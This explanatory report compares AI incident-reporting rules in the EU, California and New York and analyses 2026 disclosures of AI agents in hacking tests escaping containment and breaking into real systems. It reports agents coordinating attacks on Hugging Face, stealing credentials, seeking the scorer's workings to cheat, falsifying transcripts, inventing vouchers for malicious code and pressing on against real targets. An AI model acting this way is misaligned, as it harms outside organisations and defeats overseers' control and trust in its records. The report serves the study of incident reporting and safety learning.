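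| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
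| If people are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Regular publication | None required for incident reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

The rules also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, while both state laws apply only above 10^26. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 would normally have to report in the EU but not in California or New York.

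The deadlines differ by more than the table shows because the reporting periods start at different moments. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, with no further danger. Staff notice odd behaviour on day 0, have good reason to suspect the model on day 4, and confirm its role on day 10. The New York report is due on day 7 and the EU report on day 14. The California report is due 15 days after the developer "discovers" the incident, which could mean day 19 if discovery means suspicion, or day 25 if it means confirmation. A regulator comparing reports written on day 7 and day 25 would have first impressions from one and the results of an investigation from the other.

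### What counts as a reportable incident

The EU's threshold for harm is much lower than the American ones. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, covers four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
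- serious harm to property or the environment

The code adds a deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach", which isn't one of these four outcomes. It also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. Developers could therefore disagree in good faith about whether they must report a breach that caused no other serious harm.

In California and New York, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

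- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour

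Under both laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so it is the only kind of near miss developers must report under either law.

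SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. The definition for incident reports covers theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, while the one for whistleblower protection also covers theft that damages only property. If a criminal stole a model's weights and used them to cause $10 million in losses, the theft would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules but probably not under the reporting rules.

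The code ties near misses to the Act's definition of a serious incident but does not require a separate report for each near miss. Developers must describe patterns of near misses only if those patterns seem connected to a serious incident that occurred. They can leave these patterns and their root cause analysis out of the first report, but they must add both as the information becomes available and include them in the final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

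### What the official figures will leave out

The yearly summaries from California and New York will be the main public result of the two state laws, because both laws exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests. The summaries won't name developers, so readers won't be able to use them to compare one developer with another.

Officials may also have to leave out details that would identify a company. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk obligations. With so few companies, a description of the model or the test could reveal which one was involved.

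Readers also can't get a combined total by adding the two states' figures, because a developer that operates in both may have to report the same incident to each. If California counted 6 incidents and New York counted 5, there could be anywhere from 6 to 11 distinct incidents. Readers can't identify the duplicates from anonymised totals.

A future federal rule could also make the figures harder to compare over time. Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. New York would still require copies of those reports, but California's SB 53 does not, so California's count could fall because developers had started reporting to the federal government instead.

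The counts can't be converted into rates either. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events and the developer's response. None of them requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of agent runs, which is necessary to use the earlier formula for incident counts.

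In the EU, the number of reports may not match the number of incidents. A developer that has several similar serious incidents within the reporting period can add the later ones to its report on the first. If two developers each released a faulty update that caused five similar serious incidents in a week, one might send five reports and the other might send one.

### One event under every definition

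Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent can break into computers on a closed network. The agent finds a connection that staff forgot to block and logs in to a server owned by another company. It lists some files, none of them sensitive, before a monitor cuts the connection. It does not try to hide what it is doing.

| Rule or database | Would it count the event? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Not while it is secret, but probably as an incident once it is public | The definition includes near harm |
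| OECD monitor | Not while it is secret, but probably as a hazard if the press covers it | The event caused little or no harm but could plausibly have led to some |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | The agent isn't a high-risk system on the market |
| EU code of practice | Probably not | It looks like a near miss, unless the login counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and the agent didn't deceive its developer |
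| New York, RAISE Act | No | The definition is the same as California's |

Governments might never hear of this event, and the two public collections could include it only if someone made it public. Both state laws require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and a developer might mention the event there. These summaries are confidential, and the event would not appear in either state's count of critical safety incidents.

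If the agent disguised its traffic to get past the monitor, the fourth part of the American definition might apply. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not cover the disguise. The developer would also have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. One company might see a serious attempt to escape control and report it, while another might see a standard hacking technique in a hacking test and not report it.

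In a third version, the agent openly deletes the other company's customer records, which costs that company $2 million. This would count as an incident in both public collections if their maintainers learned of it. Under the EU code, the developer would probably have to report it as serious harm to property or as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer probably wouldn't have to report it under either American law, because nobody was injured, the agent deceived nobody and the damage was far below $1 billion.

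### Why near misses stay inside companies

A near miss inside a developer usually has no victim. If nobody outside the company notices, journalists can learn of it only from the company or from an employee who speaks out. The break-in at Hugging Face was different because it involved another company's systems. A public database is therefore more likely to include an escape that reached someone else's computers than one that staff stopped at the last internal barrier, although other developers may learn just as much from the second about how models escape.

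Developers also have reasons to keep incidents quiet, since a public account could help attackers, embarrass the company or expose it to legal claims. The EU code tries to reduce the legal risk by stating that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only for critical safety incidents involving less advanced models, and not for near misses that fall short of its definition.

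Evidence of near misses can disappear too. According to the code, information about the events leading to an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost before a developer realises it is needed. Investigators have a reason to reconstruct what happened in a serious accident, but after a near miss, staff may just fix the fault and continue the test.

Comparing two databases won't reveal how many of these events are missing. Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two lists:

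estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) / events on both lists

Suppose that 500 incidents and near misses occur and the press covers 200 of them. Database A includes 120 of the 200 and database B includes 100, with 60 in both. The formula gives 120 × 100 / 60, or 200, which is the correct number of events in the press but leaves out the other 300. The method works only if every event has some chance of being on each list, and events that remain secret have none. If both databases tended to include the same widely reported events, the estimate would be lower, falling to 150 with 80 events in both.

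Developers can still warn each other in private. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A member could, for example, tell the others how an agent had escaped a test. But companies outside the forum wouldn't get the warning, and independent researchers couldn't include the incident in their counts.

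## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about pooling case reports

Between July and October 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted on real outside systems without permission, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking ability. However the reporting laws would classify these events, the disclosures amount to case reports of one kind of failure. Pooling them should show how often it happens, what causes it and which developers' models are most prone to it.

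### What the organisations disclosed

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says the agents downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI's request, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

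OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, each by a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database and several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

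The UK's AISI found in its own tests that one agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions of this and other kinds, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Three developers disclosed break-ins in less detail. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had exploited a real website during an outside company's test. Meta confirmed the next day that its Muse Spark model had done something similar. Meta did not release a full incident report, according to ComplexDiscovery, and has not confirmed a press claim that the model altered the other company's internal systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a public log of such cases, quotes a September news report that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in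 May.

OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the breach became public in September. The company's chief strategy officer has since said that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. This suggests the breach happened during training rather than a safety test.

The table compares the cases. A dash means that the accounts cited here don't give the detail.

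| Case | Event date | Disclosure date | Unit counted | Exposure stated? | Conditions | Investigator | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | About 700 of some 1,200 agents | Roughly: tens of thousands of agents | Reduced safeguards, no direct internet access | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR with Redwood | Failures of alignment and security |
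| OpenAI, Medicare | June | September | One portal | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 30 July | 3 organisations, 6 runs | Yes: 141,006 runs | Usual safeguards off, internet on by mistake | Anthropic with Irregular | Mainly an operational failure |
| OpenAI, outside test | – | 4 August | One website | No | Reduced safeguards, internet on by mistake | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
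| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 4 August | 19 actions in 10 runs | Yes: 122 runs | Cyber filters off, internet on by design | AISI | Persistent agents, hard or faulty tasks, open internet |
| Meta | – | 5 August | One company | No | Internet on by mistake | – | Misconfiguration |
| Google | May | 18 September | 3 companies | No | Test run by Irregular | – | – |

### Agents, organisations and actions

The 700 agents, three organisations and 19 actions cannot be added into a meaningful total, because the agents are attackers, the organisations are victims, and several of the actions can belong to the same run. AISI warns that its 19 actions were not separate incidents, because most came from one agent's sustained effort.

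Even when all the cases are converted to one unit, which looks worst depends on the unit chosen. If each agent counts as one run, the Hugging Face event involved 700 runs, AISI's 10 and Anthropic's 6. By organisations breached, Anthropic's cases rank first with three, and the Hugging Face event has one. AISI's would have zero, or one if the count includes a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it on an isolated system.

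Even counting the Hugging Face incident as one case is debatable. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Cases from October introduced more units of counting. Press reports in Willison's log describe 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the US State Department. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries that it attributed to OpenAI's agents.

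Pooling reports can also count the same event twice. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of the 19 actions in AISI's report, so OpenAI also described them in its own disclosure. Adding the two reports together would give 21 actions instead of 19.

The OECD's automatic monitor has a similar problem. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combined the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models during outside tests in one entry. Three weeks later, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) listed Anthropic's three cases again. The monitor now has two entries for five reported break-ins, and three of the five appear in both.

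### What the rates measure

Only AISI and Anthropic gave both a count and an exact number of runs. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%.

This rate depends on which models AISI ran most often. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%.

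The 8% cannot be applied to normal use because AISI's conditions were different. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents were working on difficult hacking tasks, and nobody had told them which uses of the internet were off limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits.

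At a rate of 8%, a million ordinary agent runs would produce about 80,000 such events, yet AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. To estimate a rate for normal use, AISI would need to know how much each test condition contributed to the 8%. It could, for example, repeat the tasks with the filters on or with a clear rule about the internet.

The behaviour has also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet during training in May and couldn't open the files it needed. It tried to get around its internet restrictions and failed. Whether a task is possible may therefore matter more than whether it involves hacking, although one example isn't enough to establish that.

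Anthropic's rate is 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's is roughly 1,900 times as high. The two rates count different events, so their ratio doesn't measure the tests' relative danger. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which may include many in which it never had a working connection. The fourth case came either from runs that Anthropic had already reviewed, in which case the review missed it, or from other runs, which would have to be added to the total.

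Wijk and colleagues could say only that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face event, because OpenAI redacted the details. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or 0.8% of 90,000. The higher figure of 58% (700 out of 1,200) applies only to agents that had already joined the message board.

### One testing company, four developers

Irregular, the outside firm that also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, ran the tests behind all three of Anthropic's July cases, the Meta and Google cases, and the website break-in that OpenAI disclosed in August. It was not involved in AISI's tests or the Hugging Face event. Four developers therefore reported break-ins from one company's tests, so their reports are much weaker evidence of an industry-wide pattern than four unconnected reports would be.

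Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the public disclosures are "not materially separate incidents", because they came from one evaluation scenario. In that scenario, Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. But Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared root cause does not make several events one incident.

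Counting the shared error once is useful for working out how many faults to fix, but working out how many companies suffered a break-in requires a count of victims, which the disclosures don't allow. The victims in the developers' disclosures add up to eight (three from Anthropic, one each from OpenAI and Meta, and three from Google). But Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same real website. Since most of the victims are unnamed, the true number could be anywhere from three, if the lists overlap completely, to eight.

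Irregular's only figure for exposure, that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's six runs alone would imply more than 60,000 simulations if Irregular counted each run as an incident, but the total could be little more than 10,000 if it counted everything as one incident. The number of affected clients is also uncertain. In August, more than a month before Google's cases became public, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether there were other affected clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

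The companies describe the shared fault differently. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, while OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration. Irregular blames human oversight for the clash of names. An editor who sorted incidents by stated cause might put the same problem into several categories.

Misconfiguration also explains only part of what happened. It put the models in contact with real companies, but the models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's research model stopped, and Google says that Gemini did too. Anthropic warns that its three cases were not a controlled comparison, since each model faced a different scenario.

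### Why the cases are not independent

At Hugging Face, the agents recruited one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack until one agent confirmed a breakthrough, after which participation quickly rose to over 90%. Most of the 700 attackers were responding to the same discovery, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about how often an agent decides to attack.

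Statisticians have a formula for this. If n observations come in groups of size m, and r measures how alike the members of a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For one group of 700 agents and an invented r of 0.1, the effective number of independent tests is 700 / (1 + 699 × 0.1), or about 10. With r at 0.5, it is about 2. A rate calculated from the 700 agents would look very precise but might be no more informative than one from a handful of independent tests.

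AISI's runs also influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. In one of its two unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

This weakens the comparison between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour and all their runs were independent, nine or more of the ten affected runs would involve Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time. The nine Mythos 5 runs are weaker evidence of a real difference if an early one made several later ones more likely. Testers could avoid this problem by removing everything an agent leaves behind before the next run starts, and by preventing agents that run at the same time from reaching each other.

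Some models also appear in more than one case. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident, and Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's and AISI's reports. A weakness in one model can therefore lead to several reports from different organisations.

The discoveries were connected too. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and contacted Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta published five disclosures from 21 July to 5 August, but the events went back to April, so the timing of the reports partly reflects when people started looking.

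The shared cause will affect later counts too. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. If break-ins by the four developers' models become rarer, the cutoff could explain much of the decline, even if none of the models behaves better.

### How long the cases stayed hidden

AISI published its account seven days after it detected the problem. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the attack ended and one day after finding the connection. Anthropic published its cases six days after identifying them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed either. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Which incidents enter the record therefore depends partly on how well the victims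 monitor their systems.

According to Willison's log, Google knew in July about the May break-ins but did not confirm them until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google had decided that they did not warrant disclosure because the model caused no harm and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Under that rule, Anthropic might have left out its research model's break-in, since that model also stopped. Anthropic would then have reported two cases instead of three, even though its models' behaviour was the same.

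At the end of August, the public record included three cases at Anthropic, two at OpenAI, one at Meta and none at Google. Willison had joked early that month that Gemini "really needs to catch up". Google's three break-ins had already happened but were not yet public.

More old events became public in September and October. Outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. Wikimedia's investigation found edits also from May. The count for any month will probably keep rising long after the month ends, so recent months will look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by studying how late past reports arrived, but that requires many cases and fairly stable reporting habits, and these disclosures have neither.

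### Three accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face event has the most detailed record, with accounts from the victim, the developer and outside investigators. METR and Redwood count as one source here because their websites carry the same joint report.

The accounts agree on the main facts. The research model did most of the work, and Wijk and colleagues report that about 95% of the agents involved ran on it. The agents had reduced safeguards, coordinated on a message board and were trying to succeed at their assigned test. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July.

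The accounts differ over what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents broke in to obtain the test solutions. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face also said they were looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. By then, the agents had found a way to generate the secret text that counted as a correct answer. They had not submitted it because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

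That timing is good evidence for the later explanation, but it doesn't exclude the earlier one. The agents began searching for Hugging Face credentials when one of them sought a restricted dataset of another model's work on similar tasks, and they later downloaded private test files. OpenAI's technical report says more broadly that they were trying to solve the evaluation tasks, which fits both explanations. A database editor who recorded the motive in July would probably have written "stealing answers" and might have changed it in late August.

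The accounts also cover different periods. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July. The investigators' report gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's report starts on 8 May, with the agent that was filling in a spreadsheet, and includes attacks on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. The event therefore lasted three days, just over two weeks or more than two months, depending on what counts as part of it.

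The longer period matters for judging OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated the incident, so the evidence on these points comes from OpenAI's own account.

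The causes that reports give also depend on their scope. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Wijk and colleagues point to test design. An estimated 30–40% of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. But Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR itself wants a full investigation to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

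The outside investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, but they could not run the research model themselves. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

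The investigators' account was also not fully independent of OpenAI's. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact anything not already public, although the investigators said they had noted any redaction important to their conclusions. OpenAI also used their findings in its own report and contributed to Hugging Face's. So when two of these accounts agree, one may have relied on the other.

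The records that the two companies kept before they began working together are better evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting the attack, and had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Because each company found these traces separately, the match is strong evidence that they were investigating the same event.

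## How far one organisation's failures teach another

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three break-ins by its models. This is a clear case of one AI developer learning from another's failure, but there are too few such cases to show how often this happens or what helps. Airlines and banks have had far more failures, and researchers have studied years of their records to see what the companies learned.

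### Airlines whose accidents had varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied whether an airline improves more after failures with varied causes or similar ones. They examined 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An accident involved death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident was a lesser event that affected safety or could have done so.

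Two trained coders read official investigators' reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. The researchers then measured how varied the causes were, where P is the share of causes in each category:

variety = −sum of (P × ln P)

An event caused by three pilot errors scores 0. One caused by two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one caused by a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. The researchers calculated the score within single events and across all of an airline's events, using the previous three years and giving recent years more weight.

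Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents later, after adjustment for the airlines' size, age, profits and number of earlier events. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across events was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures (95% interval about 0.7 to 2.7), and the same increase in variety within single events was associated with 0.88 fewer.

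An airline executive gave the researchers an example involving two accidents at the executive's airline. One happened because a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and the other because maintenance staff forgot to replace engine covers. The two seemed unrelated until the airline realised that its emphasis on punctual departures had encouraged both mistakes. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

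The OpenAI agent that tried to get past its restrictions while filling in a spreadsheet is a similarly useful contrast to the hacking cases.

The average benefit can't apply to every airline. The 12 largest carriers had only 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, so their rate couldn't have fallen by 1.66. Haunschild and Sullivan found the benefit mainly in specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. For airlines with mixed fleets, the estimated benefit was small and not statistically significant, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit as large as the specialists'. Repeated experience of one cause helped protect an airline against it only when events had a single cause.

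The study is also observational. If investigators examined an airline's accidents unusually thoroughly, they would record more causes and the airline might also fix more of them, so some of the benefit may come from the thoroughness of the investigations.

These results mostly concern what airlines learned from their own failures. The study's measure of outside experience was the total distance flown by all airlines. Accident and incident rates at mixed-fleet airlines fell as that total grew, which could reflect lessons from other airlines but also better technology or stricter rules. Airlines also may not use the lessons available to them. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

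### Banks that learned from their neighbours

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied how the survival of US commercial banks depended on the failures and near-failures of other banks and of thrifts (savings institutions). Failures and near-failures in a bank's local market helped it survive more than distant ones did. Other banks' near-failures helped more than their outright failures, but there was no such difference for thrifts.

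A bank may learn more from local cases because it can find out more about them and because they happened under conditions like its own. It may also learn more from a bank that nearly failed and then recovered than from one that closed, because the first case may show a remedy that worked as well as what went wrong.

The bank study suggests that organisations learn more from failures in circumstances similar to their own, while the airline study suggests that they learn more when the failures have varied causes. Both can be true, because failures in similar circumstances can have different causes. An AI developer might therefore learn most from varied failures at companies whose products and test set-ups resemble its own. That is only a reasonable guess, since neither study involved AI and the airline study mainly measured airlines' own experience.

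An organisation can also draw the wrong lesson from a few cases. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, studied US banks founded between 1984 and 1998 and counted how often each had come close to failure and recovered. A little of this experience reduced a bank's chances of survival, and only a larger amount improved them. The researchers argue that managers with few cases easily credit a recovery to the wrong action. A developer that has had one or two near misses runs the same risk, and cases from other companies could help it check its explanation of them.

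However, those outside cases may be a biased sample. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that organisations see too few of one another's failures, partly because only the survivors can still be observed. As an invented example, suppose ten developers try the same monitoring method and it works for six. If all six publish their results but only one of the other four does, a reader sees a success rate of 86% (six of seven) when the true rate is 60%.

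Other companies may also blame the wrong practice for a failure. Miner and colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories. According to a summary by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2000), their advice includes comparing failed practices with successful ones and pooling information with allied firms. For example, if a developer's model escapes during a test, a competitor should check whether models stayed contained in other tests with the same set-up before blaming the set-up.

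### Near misses that look like successes

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether US airlines learn from near misses as well as accidents. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines made safety improvements after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of a major risk.

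In an earlier paper, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, two of the same researchers, Dillon and Tinsley (2008), offer a possible explanation. They argue that managers tend to judge a near miss as a success, and so feel safer after an event in which only luck prevented a failure. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, call a good outcome that follows a faulty process a "spurious success".

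Google decided not to disclose three break-ins by Gemini because the model had stopped without causing harm, but another model in the same test might not have stopped.

The airline findings seem to conflict with the bank study, in which banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures. This may be because the danger was easier to see at the banks. A bank that nearly collapses has plainly been in trouble, while an aircraft that passes too close to another still lands safely. If so, reports of near misses between AI developers should include which barriers failed and what would have happened if the last barrier had not held, because other companies may otherwise see nothing to fix.

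### How pilots and nuclear plants pass on lessons

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, so the people who read the reports don't hand out penalties. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more details. They remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

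NASA warns that readers can't tell how common a problem is from the number of reports in its incident database, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to report than others. The count is at best a minimum. The database is useful mainly because readers can learn what went wrong in a particular case and check whether the same thing could happen to them.

Someone also has to study the reports. According to Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*, most flight safety investigators work inside airlines, where one of their main jobs is to review brief reports of minor incidents and near misses. An AI developer that receives warnings from competitors would similarly need staff to compare those warnings with its own systems.

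The nuclear industry checks whether plants have acted on each other's lessons. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning about this when a valve stuck open there in 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. US nuclear utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which analyses reports from plants, sends recommendations to its members and visits plants to review how they use those recommendations. AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information, but a warning protects a company only if the company acts on it.

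### Why more reports can mean better safety

Hospital data show that a rising count can mislead. Dahlin and colleagues cite figures showing that the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50% over 25 years and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. They say that new definitions and better measurement explain part of the hospital increase, and that other researchers dispute the numbers. They still conclude that hospitals have improved little, if at all.

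A hospital's error reports can rise while its errors fall. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 errors a year and staff report 10% of them, for 100 reports. It then stops punishing people who report mistakes. The next year it makes 800 errors and staff report 30%, for 240 reports. A manager who judged wards by their number of reports would punish them for improving, and staff would go back to reporting fewer errors.

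Near misses are especially easy to leave out of incident records. Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson say in *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety* (2015) that health care underuses near misses because staff report too few of them and the term has no clear definition. Two hospitals with identical errors could therefore record very different numbers of near misses.

The same problem arose with aircraft. Haunschild and Sullivan note that a computerised surveillance system introduced in 1984 substantially increased the number of incidents that airlines reported. Accidents are much harder to hide, so they checked their results by analysing accidents separately. More varied causes were still associated with lower accident rates.

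Hospitals can look for unreported errors by reviewing a random sample of patient records. AI developers could do the same with agent transcripts, including those that no monitor has flagged. If reports rise but the share of sampled transcripts with violations stays the same, the developer has probably become better at noticing or reporting violations. This check works only if the reviewers can recognise a violation.

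### Lessons about procedures and lessons about models

Whether a lesson from one AI developer's failure applies to another developer depends on what caused the failure. A flaw in how people set up a test can affect any model, but a problem that comes from how one developer trained its model may not occur in another developer's model.

| What one organisation learned | Where the cause lies | How another developer could check |
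|---|---|---|
| A supposedly closed test had internet access | Procedure | Try to reach an outside website from inside the test |
| An invented target had a real website's name | Procedure | Look up every invented name before testing |
| A grader missed polite refusals | The grader and the model's style | Have people grade a sample of answers from each model |
| Agents looked for ways to cheat on impossible tasks | The test and the model | Give its own agents impossible tasks in a closed network |
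| A model continued an attack despite signs that the target was real | Mainly the model | Stage the same signs in a simulation |

Lessons about procedure, and their remedies, apply whatever model a company uses. For example, when Irregular cut off internet access in its tests, the change applied to every developer whose models went through those tests.

Lessons about models are harder to transfer because the same weakness can be common in one model and rare in another. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gray Swan found cheating rates from under 1% to over 60% across models given the same scenarios. A failure found at one developer is worth looking for at others, but the first developer's rate is a poor guide to how common the failure will be in their models.

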